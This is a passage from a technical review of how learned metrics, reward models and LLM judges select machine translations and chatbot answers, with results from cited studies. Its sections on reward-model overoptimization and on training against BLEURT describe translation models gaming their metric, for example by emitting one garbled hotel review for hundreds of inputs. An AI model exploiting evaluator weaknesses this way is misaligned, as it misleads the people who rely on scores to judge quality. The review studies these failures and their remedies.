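Freitag, Grangier and colleagues tested MBR on news translation between English and German. They drew 1,000 samples for each source sentence and ran MBR with five metrics: BLEU, chrF, YiSi (which matches contextual embeddings, much as BERTScore does) and two versions of BLEURT. The newer BLEURT's training data included random sentence pairs, because a large pool of samples contains some very bad translations. Nine professional translators then marked errors in the selected translations under MQM, where lower scores are better. The BLEU and log-probability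 columns are for English–German.

| Method | BLEU | Log-probability | MQM, English–German | MQM, German–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 34.3 | −11.5 | 2.03 | 0.35 |
| MBR with BLEU | 34.7 | −11.2 | 1.86 | 0.32 |
| MBR with chrF | 34.2 | −13.2 | 2.14 | 0.38 |
| MBR with YiSi | 34.2 | −11.4 | 2.45 | 0.31 |
| MBR with older BLEURT | 29.2 | −18.7 | 1.57 | 0.30 |
| MBR with newer BLEURT | 25.4 | −24.4 | 1.66 | 0.27 |
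| Human translation | 31.5 | −38.0 | 0.39 | 0.45 |

For English–German, both versions of BLEURT significantly reduced the error score compared with beam search, by 23% and 18%. The newer version cut major errors of inappropriate terminology from 151 to 98 and major omissions from 18 to 7. German–English left less room for improvement because beam search already made few errors. The human translation in that direction scored worse than every machine output because it contained critical errors.

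MBR with BLEURT lowered BLEU from 34.3 to 25.4, even though the translators found fewer errors. The selected translations were also much less probable than those from beam search. Overlap metrics give higher scores to the most common wording because it is the most likely to recur in other samples, so MBR with BLEU mostly reproduced the beam-search output. BLEURT can give a high score to a translation with different words and sentence structure.

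Freitag and colleagues also checked how well model samples replace a human reference. They ranked the 1,000 candidates for each sentence by their BLEURT scores against one human translation. The candidate that MBR selected had a median rank of 8, while the beam-search translation would have ranked 181st. Choosing a candidate with a second human translation as the reference gave a median rank of 18, so by BLEURT's measure the 1,000 machine translations together worked better as references than one human translation.

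Whether MBR improves translations depends on the quality of the model. Freitag and colleagues repeated the test with a model of 93 million parameters instead of 375 million, and had professional translators rate the translations from 0 to 6. MBR raised the larger model's average rating from 4.47 to 4.67. It lowered the smaller model's rating from 4.31 to 3.55, although the BLEURT score rose slightly. When they mixed samples from the two models, the smaller model's samples did more harm as candidates than as stand-ins for the reference.

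With a pool of only 8 random candidates for English–German and 13 for German–English, instead of 1,000, MBR still beat beam search on BLEURT. Comparing each of the 1,000 candidates with just five samples cut the number of comparisons from a million to 5,000 and kept a large lead for English–German. These results are weaker evidence than the ratings because BLEURT both selected the translations and scored them.

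Reranking did badly on the same English–German samples. Freitag and colleagues tried two versions of COMET-QE, a reference-free metric related to COMET. The translators rated the selected texts 4.05 and 3.44 on average, below beam search's 4.47. Some of these texts had serious errors or were unrelated to the source. Freitag and colleagues suggest that the pool contained some very poor samples, which MBR penalises for being unlike the rest, while a reranker relies entirely on the metric to detect them.

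### Reranking and MBR compared

*Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on four datasets, using large models for English–German and English–Russian and small ones for English–German and English–French. The candidates came from beam search or from *nucleus sampling*, which avoids many of the worst samples by excluding the least probable words at each step.

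They tested reranking with COMET-QE alone, and with a weighted sum of four reference-free metrics and the model's log-probability. They also tested MBR with COMET, and a two-stage method in which the weighted reranker makes a shortlist and MBR chooses from it. Cutting 200 candidates to a shortlist of 50, for example, reduces the MBR comparisons from 40,000 to 2,500.

Professional translators saw the competing translations of 300 sentences per dataset side by side and rated each translation from 1 to 5. An asterisk marks results significantly better than beam search.

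| Method | English–German, large | English–Russian, large | English–German, small | English–French, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 4.28 | 3.62 | 3.68 | 3.92 |
| COMET-QE alone | 4.19 | 3.25 | 3.67 | 3.63 |
| Weighted reranker | 4.33 | 3.65 | 3.90* | 4.05* |
| MBR with COMET | 4.27 | 3.66 | 3.79* | 4.05* |
| Weighted reranker, then MBR | 4.30 | 3.72* | 3.83* | 4.09* |

Reranking with COMET-QE alone never beat beam search, although it raised the COMET score on all four datasets. The weighted reranker did better, probably because its metrics don't all make the same mistakes. The small models gained more than the large ones.

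Fernandes and colleagues then had translators mark errors in the output of the two large models. For English–Russian, the two-stage method cut major and critical errors from 288 to 179. For English–German, no method was significantly better than beam search, and MBR alone did slightly worse.

These two studies made a strong case for using learned metrics as selectors. The improvement showed in professional translators' judgments, not just in another metric's scores, and it required no retraining of the translation model. The gain was largest with a metric trained on human ratings, while selecting with BLEU changed little. However, some later human evaluations found no gain from selecting with a single metric.

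The comparison with beam search also doesn't show how good the selectors were, because a selector could beat beam search and still miss most of the available improvement. Nobody rated all the candidates in each pool, so the best one is unknown and recovery can't be calculated.

### Reranking with large language models

Reranking has since done better when language models produce the translations. Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, used the reference-free metric CometKiwi to choose among up to 1,024 translations by Qwen2.5 models of five sizes. Four bilingual annotators scored 50 English–Japanese segments for each model size on ESA's scale of 0 to 100.

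| Model parameters | Single sample | Best of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 |

Every model improved, and the largest slightly exceeded the human reference, which scored 73.5. The test was small, and the baseline was a single random sample, which is easier to beat than beam search. The two smallest models gained 17 and 23 points, while the largest gained 5. A stronger model leaves less room for improvement, and its candidates may also be closer in quality and so harder to rank.

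In English–Icelandic translation, the models often mixed in words from unrelated languages such as Chinese, and BLEU fell sharply with selection for all but the largest model. CometKiwi and the other neural metrics did not detect the problem, and their scores kept rising as the pool grew.

How a system generates candidates also affects which translations a selector can choose. *Ladders in Chaos* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 independent translations with 30 produced in sequence, where each new prompt asked the model to improve on its earlier attempts. A larger version of CometKiwi then selected from each pool. Human annotators found the translations selected from the sequence more fluent and better in style, but less accurate.

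Selection can also begin before a translation is complete. *Quality-Aware Decoding* (2025), which is separate from the 2022 study, trains a second model to estimate the quality of partial translations and uses those estimates during generation.

### MBR with an LLM judge

MBR can also choose among answers to general requests. Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, replaced the translation metric with Prometheus, an LLM judge with 7 billion parameters. Prometheus grades a candidate from 1 to 5, given the request and a reference answer. In MBR, each of the other candidates is used in turn as the reference. Prometheus can also grade without a reference, so Wu and colleagues could compare MBR and best-of-n with the same judge.

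Five Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters each generated 30 sampled answers per request. GPT-4o evaluated the selected answers on two benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often an answer beats one by GPT-4, with a correction for length, and MT-Bench grades answers from 1 to 10. The table shows the average change from *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most probable next token.

| Selection method | AlpacaEval 2.0, percentage points | MT-Bench, points |
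|---|---|---|
| Longest answer | −3.5 | −0.04 |
| MBR with ROUGE | +1.3 | +0.11 |
| MBR with BERTScore | +1.5 | +0.08 |
| Best-of-30 with Prometheus | +1.7 | +0.13 |
| MBR with Prometheus | +3.6 | +0.28 |

MBR also beat best-of-30 with each of the five other judges tested on MT-Bench. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, MBR gained 0.41 points and best-of-30 gained 0.06. The Llama judge's prompt described the other candidate as the best possible answer from a human expert and included an instruction that a good answer should share that candidate's content and style.

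Wu, Fernandes and colleagues offer two explanations: LLM judges grade more accurately with a reference, and averaging many grades reduces the effect of individual mistakes. Averaging also breaks ties, which are common when a judge can give only five different grades. But MBR needs about 30 times as many grades as best-of-30, so the comparison doesn't separate the value of consensus from the value of grading each candidate many times. A reward model, which gives each answer a single score on a continuous scale, did slightly better than MBR with Prometheus, gaining 0.34 points on MT-Bench.

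There is little evidence from human judges. Four volunteers compared answers by Llama-2-70B on 60 requests. They preferred the MBR answer 18 times and the greedy one 10 times, and rated the rest equal, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Best-of-30 beat greedy decoding 13 to 11.

Agreement on the order of the candidates was also low. For one Llama model, Wu, Fernandes and colleagues computed the rank correlation between MBR scores and GPT-4o's grades for each request. The average was between 0.05 and 0.14, depending on the judge. Judges with higher correlations still generally brought larger gains.

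To avoid running MBR on every request, they also trained models, for each training prompt, to favour the answer with the highest MBR score over the one with the lowest. After three rounds of training, the AlpacaEval win rate of a 13-billion-parameter model with greedy decoding rose from 8.2% to 15.3%. The original model had reached 13.6% with MBR.

### When good answers differ in kind

Good answers to an open request may not resemble one another the way correct translations of a sentence tend to. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) gives the example of a prompt about a customer's router that keeps losing its connection. The prompt asks for either a list of steps to fix it or an email requesting a replacement, but not both. MBR with BLEURT selected the one candidate that mixed the two formats, because it had something in common with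 all the others.

To measure how often this happens, they generated 350,000 responses to 3,000 prompts, with several kinds of response per prompt, such as a single sentence, a paragraph, a list and a table. They then checked whether the response MBR selected from the whole pool was also its choice among responses of the same kind. The two choices matched in only 36% of cases with BERTScore and 48% with BLEURT.

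One proposed remedy ignores similarities below a threshold, and another groups the responses and applies MBR only within the largest group. The threshold raised the win rate against GPT-4o on single-turn MT-Bench questions from 76% to 90%, as judged by Prometheus, but brought no gain on multi-turn questions or on AlpacaEval. Grouping brought smaller gains on all three, but it still discards a correct answer that belongs to a small group.

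Other work changes the similarity measure or the set of possible answers. *Reducing Hallucination in Enterprise AI Workflows via Hybrid Utility Minimum Bayes Risk* (2026) combines embedding similarity with ROUGE, so that both meaning and wording count. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) describes how to construct the best answer instead of picking a sampled one, which is possible when answers have a simple structure. For example, if three samples are 10, 12 and 17 and the loss is squared error, the best answer is their mean, 13, which was not sampled. For many such structures, computation grows only linearly with the number of samples.

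A correct minority answer can win if the votes have different weights. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (Fernandez Astudillo, Sultan and colleagues, 2025) combines MBR with a reward model. Suppose three solutions to a math problem give the answer 12 and have rewards of 0.2 each, while two give 15 and have rewards of 0.9 and 0.8. A plain vote selects 12, but weighting each vote by its reward selects 15, by 1.7 to 0.6.

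Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues weight each sample in proportion to e^(reward/β). When β is very large, the weights are nearly equal and the method becomes ordinary MBR. When β is very small, the sample with the highest reward gets nearly all the weight, as in best-of-n. Which extreme works better depends on how good the reward model is compared with the model that generates the answers. On math and coding problems, they found that their method matched or beat the better of the two.

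## What happens when texts are chosen for a high score, 2022 to 2024

A metric's scores can contain random error, which raises some scores and lowers others without any pattern, and systematic error, which raises the scores of a whole class of texts, such as fluent translations that contain a wrong number. Both do more harm when the scores are used to choose which text to keep, because error has probably raised the highest score.

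### Random and systematic error

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the effect of random error under simple assumptions. Suppose each score is the candidate's true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. The expected quality of a candidate with a given score is then

mean quality + (score − mean score) × V(quality) / (V(quality) + V(noise))

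where V is the variance. If the two variances are equal, a candidate that scores 2 points above average is, on average, only 1 point better than average. The next table applies this to the winner of a best-of-n selection when both variances are 1.

| Average for one input | Best of 4 | Best of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's score, above the mean | 1.46 | 3.66 |
| Winner's true quality, above the mean | 0.73 | 1.83 |
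| True quality of the best candidate, above the mean | 1.03 | 2.59 |

The winning text's score is twice as far above the mean score as its quality is above the mean quality. Selecting by score recovers 71% of the possible gain in quality for both pool sizes, which matches the within-input correlation between score and quality. Random error of this kind reduces the gain, but selecting from a larger pool still gives better texts.

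Systematic error in a metric can make a larger pool of candidates harmful. Suppose 1% of the texts a model generates have a serious fault, and the metric scores them above every sound candidate. The selector then returns a faulty text whenever the pool contains one, which happens for 4% of inputs with a pool of 4 and 72% with a pool of 128.

### How far selection moves the output

Researchers measure the strength of selection by how much it changes the distribution of texts that users get. Let p(y) be the probability that the model generates text y, and q(y) the probability that best-of-n returns it. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is

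Σ q(y) × log(q(y) / p(y)), summed over all texts y

The divergence is zero if selection changes nothing, and it is measured in nats when natural logarithms are used. For best-of-n, the usual formula is log n − (n − 1)/n. This gives 0.64 nats for 4 candidates, 3.9 for 128 and 5.9 for 1,000, so the divergence grows much more slowly than the compute needed to generate the candidates.

The formula follows from the rank of the highest-scoring text. Let u be the share of the model's texts that score below a given text. For one random text, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, u has density n × u^(n − 1). The average of log u under this density is −1/n, so the average of log(n × u^(n − 1)) is log n − (n − 1)/n.

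*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this value is only an upper bound, although many earlier papers had treated it as exact. If a model has two equally likely outputs, selection can at most double the probability of the better one, so the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The bound is close to the true value when the same text seldom appears twice in a pool, as is usual with longer texts. The proof assumes that each candidate has a fixed score, whereas MBR scores depend on the other samples. But no rule that keeps one of n independent samples can make a text more than n times as likely, so the divergence for MBR is at most log n, or 4.9 nats for 128 samples.

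Gao and colleagues measured how quality changes as selection gets stronger. They used *reward models*, which are trained on human preferences to score a language model's answers, much as BLEURT and COMET are trained on ratings of translations. Human ratings of so many answers would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They used this model to label the better answer in each pair, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they selected answers with the small models and scored them with the large one.

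The large model's scores rose at first and later fell, while the small models' scores kept rising. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gain in the large model's score from best-of-n was close to

d × (α − β × d)

where α and β depend on the small reward model. The gain is greatest at d = α / 2β. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which is a divergence of 4 nats or a pool of about 150 candidates. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 candidates, and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000.

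Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to systematic error on texts unlike the training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model learns to give them higher scores, even at lengths where extra text no longer helps. Normally distributed random error can't explain the fall, because it only makes quality rise more slowly than the score. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more training data also helped. Gao and colleagues measured "true" quality with another model's score, so the experiment leaves out any difference between that score and what people want.

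*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports similar overoptimisation in methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) add the amount of training data to the formula. They find that the attainable gain grows roughly with the square root of the divergence or of log M, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Once the divergence exceeds about log M, stronger selection brings no further improvement and may do harm. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M but raises the highest attainable gain by only about 41%.

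### Wrong numbers and names

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used selection to find which errors COMET overlooks. They drew 100 samples for each of about 1,000 news sentences in each direction between English and German, and ran MBR with several metrics. For a German sentence about a musician who had left his band in 1970, MBR with COMET selected a translation that gave the year as 1980. In another case, it selected a translation that misspelled the Algerian president's name. Most samples in such pools had the correct number or name.

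Amrhein and Sennrich counted these errors by comparing the numbers in each translation with those in the source, and the names with those in a human translation. The table shows F1 scores in percent. Even correct translations score below 100, because the program counts "15:00" for "3 pm" as an error.

| Method | Numbers, German–English | Numbers, English–German | Names, German–English | Names, English–German |
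|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human translation | 94.8 | 95.7 | 73.7 | 77.7 |
| Beam search | 95.9 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| MBR with BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 | 65.1 | 62.5 |
| MBR with COMET trained on direct assessment | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| MBR with COMET trained on MQM | 82.4 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 53.3 |

A manual check confirmed the differences. About 4.4% of the numbers were wrong in texts chosen with BLEU, 7.2% with the first COMET model and 16.6% with the second.

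Amrhein and Sennrich then changed single characters in a human translation and measured the drop in its average COMET score against the 100 samples. For German–English, changing one digit in a number lowered the score by 0.024, while changing one letter in an ordinary noun lowered it by 0.270. Two correct human translations of the same sentence typically differed in score by 0.111. A small difference in score between two correct wordings can therefore outweigh the penalty for a wrong digit, so averaging over many correct samples doesn't protect against the error.

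Poor samples were only part of the cause. When Amrhein and Sennrich compared altered translations with two human references instead, changes to numbers still lowered the score much less than changes to nouns. They also retrained COMET with about 61,000 extra examples that paired wrong numbers or names with lower scores. The retrained model selected translations with fewer such errors, but its F1 score for numbers was still below that of MBR with BLEU in both directions. They suspect that the language model inside COMET represents different numbers, and different rare names, too similarly for a little extra training to separate them.

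Beam search made fewer of these errors, so COMET's weakness does less harm when the metric only compares beam-search translations. MBR exposes the weakness by searching a varied pool for the translations that COMET scores highest.

### Training a translator to raise its score

A selector can only pick from texts already in the pool, but training can make a highly scored kind of text common even if the original model almost never produced it. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested this with *minimum risk training*. For each source sentence, the translation model generates 12 candidates and a metric scores them against the reference. Training then makes the higher-scoring candidates more probable. The next candidates come from the changed model, so the effect of a small systematic error in the metric can build up over thousands of steps.

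Yan and colleagues took ordinary translation models for six language directions and trained them further with one metric at a time. The table shows how English–German scores had changed when the training metric peaked.

| Metric used in training | Its own score | BLEU | BERTScore | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| COMET | +13.4% | −14.8% | −3.0% | +13.4% |
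| BLEURT | +15.0% | −100% | −107% | −435% |
| BARTScore | +92.2% | −100% | −177% | −574% |

A drop of more than 100% means the score became negative. Training with BLEURT ruined the translations, although it raised BLEURT's own score by 15%. For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, the model produced the same German text, a garbled hotel review praising the location and the staff. Another 386 outputs were the same review with one letter capitalised differently.

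Yan and colleagues call such a text a *universal adversarial translation*, because it gets a high score whatever the reference is. BLEURT gave the hotel review 0.87 when the reference was "123" and 0.83 when it was "May the sunshine always be with you."

Training for a high BARTScore led to a different kind of failure, in which the German–English model often produced just the word "Mallorca!" over and over. Repetition raises BARTScore, as the earlier tests with damaged texts had shown. Scoring in the candidate-to-reference direction didn't solve the problem, because the model then learned endings it could add to a correct translation without lowering the score.

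The hotel review probably came from the translation model's training data, which contained so many similar reviews that the model could easily learn to produce one for any input. Yan and colleagues suggest that BLEURT's high scores for the review are also related to its training data, which included ratings of translations and a large amount of artificial text. They attribute BARTScore's failure to its formula.

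The problem with BLEURT also depended on the language. It was severe for English–Chinese, where BLEU fell by 97%, and milder for English–Finnish. Translations into English stayed intact, and training with BLEURT raised their COMET scores. Training with BARTScore lowered scores on the other metrics in all six translation directions, though only slightly for Finnish–English.

BERTScore remained stable in every direction, never rising by as much as 1%, and the other metrics hardly fell. BERTScore compares individual tokens with the reference, so few tokens in an unrelated hotel review match it well. This shows that BERTScore is hard to exploit in this way, but not that it can identify the best of several good translations.

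To prevent the collapse, Yan and colleagues combined the metric's training loss with the ordinary loss for predicting each token of the reference:

L = λ × L(metric) + (1 − λ) × L(tokens)

Values of λ between 0.4 and 0.6 worked best with BLEURT on English–German. Yan and colleagues also trained with two metrics at once, and adding either BERTScore or COMET to BLEURT stopped the model from repeating itself. The entropy of the output sentences, their measure of variety, was 6.58 bits with BLEURT alone, equivalent to about 96 equally common sentences. With either pair of metrics it was 11.55 bits, the same as for the human translations. The second metric helps only if it has a different weakness. The researchers judged the improved models by automatic scores, which can't reveal a fault that all the metrics share.

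### Metric bias spreads to related metrics

A common precaution is to select translations with one metric and evaluate them with another. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested whether this works. They use *metric bias* to mean that selecting with a metric raises its score, and the scores of similar metrics, by more than quality improves.

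Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google language model, generated 128 translations of each source sentence. Either MBR or reranking with a reference-free metric then selected one, which was compared with the model's greedy translation. The table shows automatic scores averaged over 14 language pairs. Lower is better for MetricX, and higher for the others. XCOMET and CometKiwi belong to the same family as COMET.

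| Selection method | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi-XXL | COMET-22 | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 76.8 | 85.2 | 57.2 |
| MBR with MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 79.0 | 84.9 | 50.3 |
| MBR with XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 80.8 | 85.0 | 50.4 |
| Reranking with CometKiwi-XXL | 1.43 | 86.6 | 85.5 | 85.2 | 51.7 |
| MBR with chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 77.6 | 85.7 | 58.6 |

The translations selected with each metric scored best on that metric. Selection with MetricX also raised XCOMET by 3.2 points and CometKiwi by 2.2, although both belong to a different family of metrics. Someone who used XCOMET as an independent check would have concluded that selection with MetricX worked. chrF, which compares characters, fell sharply, but this could mean only that the selected translations used different words from the reference, so automatic scores alone can't show which metric is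 right.

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, found that the effect also spread to related metrics in Tower, a translation model. Using MBR with COMET to choose among 20 English–Chinese candidates per sentence raised the COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4. Earlier comparisons of COMET scores with human preferences suggest that people would normally prefer a system with a gain of that size more than 90% of the time. But chrF fell from 43.2 to 39.8, and BLEURT fell slightly too. COMET and chrF changed in the same direction for about 63% of sentences, so a minority of sentences caused the disagreement.

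The bias also affects LLM judges. When Pombal and colleagues used the judge Prometheus 2 to select Chinese–English translations, the judge's average grade for the translations rose from 3.54 to 4.06, but their COMET score fell from 81.6 to 80.8.

Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, found that the problem persists across several variants of MBR. Their remedy keeps only the strongest patterns in the table of similarities between candidates, treating the rest as noise, before computing the averages. This improved scores on several metrics other than the one used for selection, mostly when the selection metric was neural. However, they tested it only with automatic scores.

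### Human ratings of the selected translations

Kovacs and colleagues also had people rate the translations. They chose 400 source segments in each of six language pairs: Chinese–English, and English into German, Hausa, Swahili, Hindi and Malayalam. Raters marked errors under MQM, where lower scores are better. One rater scored all the translations of a given segment, so differences in strictness between raters could not affect the comparison.

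Selection with a single metric did not generally beat greedy decoding, whether by MBR or by reranking. In four cases it was significantly worse:

- MBR with MetricX for Chinese–English;
- reranking with the reference-free version of MetricX for English–Malayalam;
- reranking with a reference-free COMET for African languages, for English–Swahili;
- MBR with a COMET for Indian languages, for English–Malayalam.

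Other neural metrics had rated these same translations as significantly better than the greedy ones.

In one example, a Chinese customer asks whether an order has shipped, and the seller answers, in effect, "not yet, this afternoon". MBR with MetricX and MBR with XCOMET selected the same fluent translation, in which the seller says the item isn't in stock yet. The rater gave it 10 penalty points for accuracy errors, but MetricX rated it better than the greedy translation and XCOMET gave it a perfect score. CometKiwi and COMET-22 scored it below the greedy translation.

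In many cases, selection made translations more fluent but less accurate. For Chinese–English user reviews, MBR with MetricX cut the average score for fluency errors from 0.51 to 0.22 but raised that for accuracy errors from 1.23 to 2.36. This procedure doesn't give MetricX the source, so MBR can select a fluent mistake that many samples share.

### Averaging ranks from several metrics

Since CometKiwi and COMET-22 had caught the stock error that MetricX and XCOMET missed, a combination of metrics might avoid many such mistakes. Kovacs and colleagues combined them by *rank averaging*. Each metric ranks all the candidates for an input from 0 (best) to n − 1 (worst), and the selector picks the candidate with the lowest average rank. An example with four candidates and three metrics:

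| Candidate | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Metric 3 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2.00 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| c | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| d | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.33 |

Metric 1 alone would select a, which the other two metrics rank last. Rank averaging selects b. Ranks can be averaged even when the metrics have different scales, and a single extreme score can't decide the result. But a trivial difference between two scores counts as much as a large one. The method also can't remove a bias that most of the metrics share.

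The most successful ensemble in the human evaluation combined every metric whose licence allows commercial use. It included MetricX with and without a reference, COMET-22, CometKiwi, BLEURT, an embedding metric, and four metrics based on overlap or edit distance, such as BLEU and chrF. For African and Indian languages, it also included the specialised versions of COMET. It was significantly better than greedy decoding over all six language pairs and had the best result in every pair except English–Hindi.

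The gain was not uniform. The next table shows average MQM scores by type of text for the two pairs from WMT's 2023 test.

| Language pair and text | Greedy decoding | MBR with MetricX | Rank-averaged ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, news | 1.95 | 3.47 | 2.16 |
| English–German, user reviews | 3.66 | 3.30 | 2.81 |
| English–German, social media | 1.29 | 1.17 | 1.04 |
| English–German, speech | 3.59 | 3.37 | 2.88 |
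| Chinese–English, news | 3.56 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| Chinese–English, user reviews | 2.28 | 2.93 | 2.06 |
| Chinese–English, manuals | 1.70 | 2.60 | 1.58 |

The ensemble beat greedy decoding on five of the seven kinds of text, but not on news in either pair. Each row covers only part of the 400 segments, so small differences may be due to chance.

Running MBR with many metrics takes a lot of compute, so Kovacs and colleagues also tried the less compute-intensive two-stage method, which first uses reference-free metrics to make a shortlist.

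### Why earlier evaluations favoured MBR

Professional translators clearly preferred MBR with BLEURT to beam search in 2021, but single metrics failed as selectors three years later. Kovacs and colleagues think this is mainly because translation models improved. In the 2021 study, human translations were much better than beam search for English–German. In 2024, Gemini's greedy translations were rated better than the human references in all six language pairs, and they contained few fluency errors. If selection used to help mainly by making translations more fluent, little of that benefit remains, but the metric's mistakes still do harm.

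The earlier evidence partly supports this. Small translation models gained more than large ones in the 2022 comparison of reranking and MBR. But in 2021, MBR with BLEURT made a very small model's translations worse, so a weaker model doesn't always benefit more.

The measured gain from reranking also depends on the baseline. The 2025 test in which reranking helped all five Qwen2.5 models compared reranked translations with single random samples, which are easier to beat than greedy translations.

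Another possible reason is the choice of metric, since Kovacs and colleagues did not have people rate translations selected with BLEURT. They did compare each metric's scores with the ratings they had collected. BLEURT agreed with the ratings about as well as MetricX did, better in some language pairs and worse in others, so they doubt that using it would have changed the result. For English–German, no single metric had a Kendall's tau above 0.14. These figures cover only translations that some method had already selected, and may differ for the full pools of 128.

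Kovacs and colleagues also considered whether unfamiliar kinds of text, such as social media posts, had made the metrics less reliable, but found no clear pattern. Their test used only one rater per segment, so it could have missed a small benefit from a single metric, though it was sensitive enough to detect the benefit of the ensemble.

### Rankings that include systems with selection

Metric bias can distort a comparison between systems when only some select their output with a metric. In the WMT 2024 competition, a version of Tower selected its translations using MBR with COMET. Pombal and colleagues report that it ranked first in all 11 language pairs by automatic metrics, but not by human ratings.

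They tried to correct for this by training a model to predict a translation's COMET score from its scores on other metrics, using translations not selected with COMET. They then replaced the inflated scores of Tower's selected translations with the predicted ones. In their main test, this ranked the strongest systems with an accuracy of 0.685, only slightly better than COMET's 0.678. The other metrics are also biased towards the selected translations, so they can't fully correct the score.

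A year later, WMT's organisers also warned, in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025), that their automatic ranking may favour systems that use reranking or MBR. The ranking combines two LLM judges with three trained metrics to make it harder to exploit. But the trained metrics tend to agree with one another, and some participants had used the same judging prompt to train their systems.

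The human evaluation replaces the automatic ranking for the systems it includes, and the automatic rank is the official result for the rest. With 36 teams competing, the organisers could afford human ratings for about 18 systems per language pair, and they used the automatic scores to choose which ones. A system that does not use a metric to select its output could therefore miss the human evaluation because competitors that use one have inflated scores.

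## Language models as judges from 2023

BLEURT and COMET learn from human ratings what a good text is. An LLM judge gets its criteria from a prompt written in ordinary language, so someone who wants to score summaries for coherence instead of fluency only has to change the instructions. There are four main ways to ask for a judgement:

- In *pointwise* judging, the model scores one candidate at a time, often with a rubric that describes what each score means.
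- In *pairwise* judging, it reads two candidates and names the better one or declares a tie.
- In *listwise* judging, it ranks all the candidates in one answer.
- In error marking, it lists a candidate's errors and their severity, and a formula turns the list into a score.

Judging 16 candidates pointwise takes 16 calls to the model. Comparing every pair takes 120 calls, or 240 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Ranking all the candidates in one list takes only one call, but *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that results were most sensitive to candidate order when the judge was asked directly for a ranked list. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) also reports that the effect of order grew with the number of answers.

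Scoring and direct comparison can favor different answers. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), judges scored each answer twice, and the answer with the higher average often did not win the direct comparison. GPT-5-Chat was more consistent than most judges, but it too did poorly on the harder questions.

### Scores from a prompt

In *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*, Kocmi and Federmann (2023) introduced GEMBA, a set of prompts for GPT models. With the main prompt, the model scores a translation from 0 (no meaning preserved) to 100 (perfect meaning and grammar). They counted how many pairs of translation systems GEMBA ranked in the same order as human MQM ratings from WMT 2022.

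| Metric | System pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| GEMBA with GPT-4 | 89.8% |
| GEMBA with GPT-4, no reference | 87.6% |
| MetricX XXL | 85.0% |
| BLEURT-20 | 84.7% |
| BERTScore | 77.4% |
| BLEU | 70.8% |

Small GPT-3 models did little better than guessing. GPT-4 scored between 87.6% and 91.2% across all eight prompts, while GPT-3.5-turbo ranged from 62.0% to 89.4%. The strength of the model still mattered in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026), which used GEMBA to find bad English translations of Pali texts. With the stronger model, the worst-scored tenth of the translations contained 47% of the translations in which the author had found major errors.

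The GPT-4 scores were much less useful for telling single translations apart. When GPT-4 scored without a reference translation, 60.6% of its scores were 95, 14.1% were 100 and 13.0% were 90. At these frequencies, two translations picked at random from the whole test set would tie about 41% of the time, and a selector using only these scores would have to choose between them at random. Averages over thousands of segments can still separate two systems, because one system gets a 95 or 100 slightly more often.

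Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-Eval*, tried to get finer scores out of the same kind of model. Their prompt describes the task and one criterion, such as coherence from 1 to 5. The model first writes its own list of evaluation steps, which then becomes part of the prompt for every text. Instead of taking the single number that the model outputs, G-Eval weights each possible score by its probability:

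score = Σ p(s) × s, summed over the scores s from 1 to 5

Suppose the most probable score for two summaries is 4, but the model divides the remaining probability differently:

| | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Most probable score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
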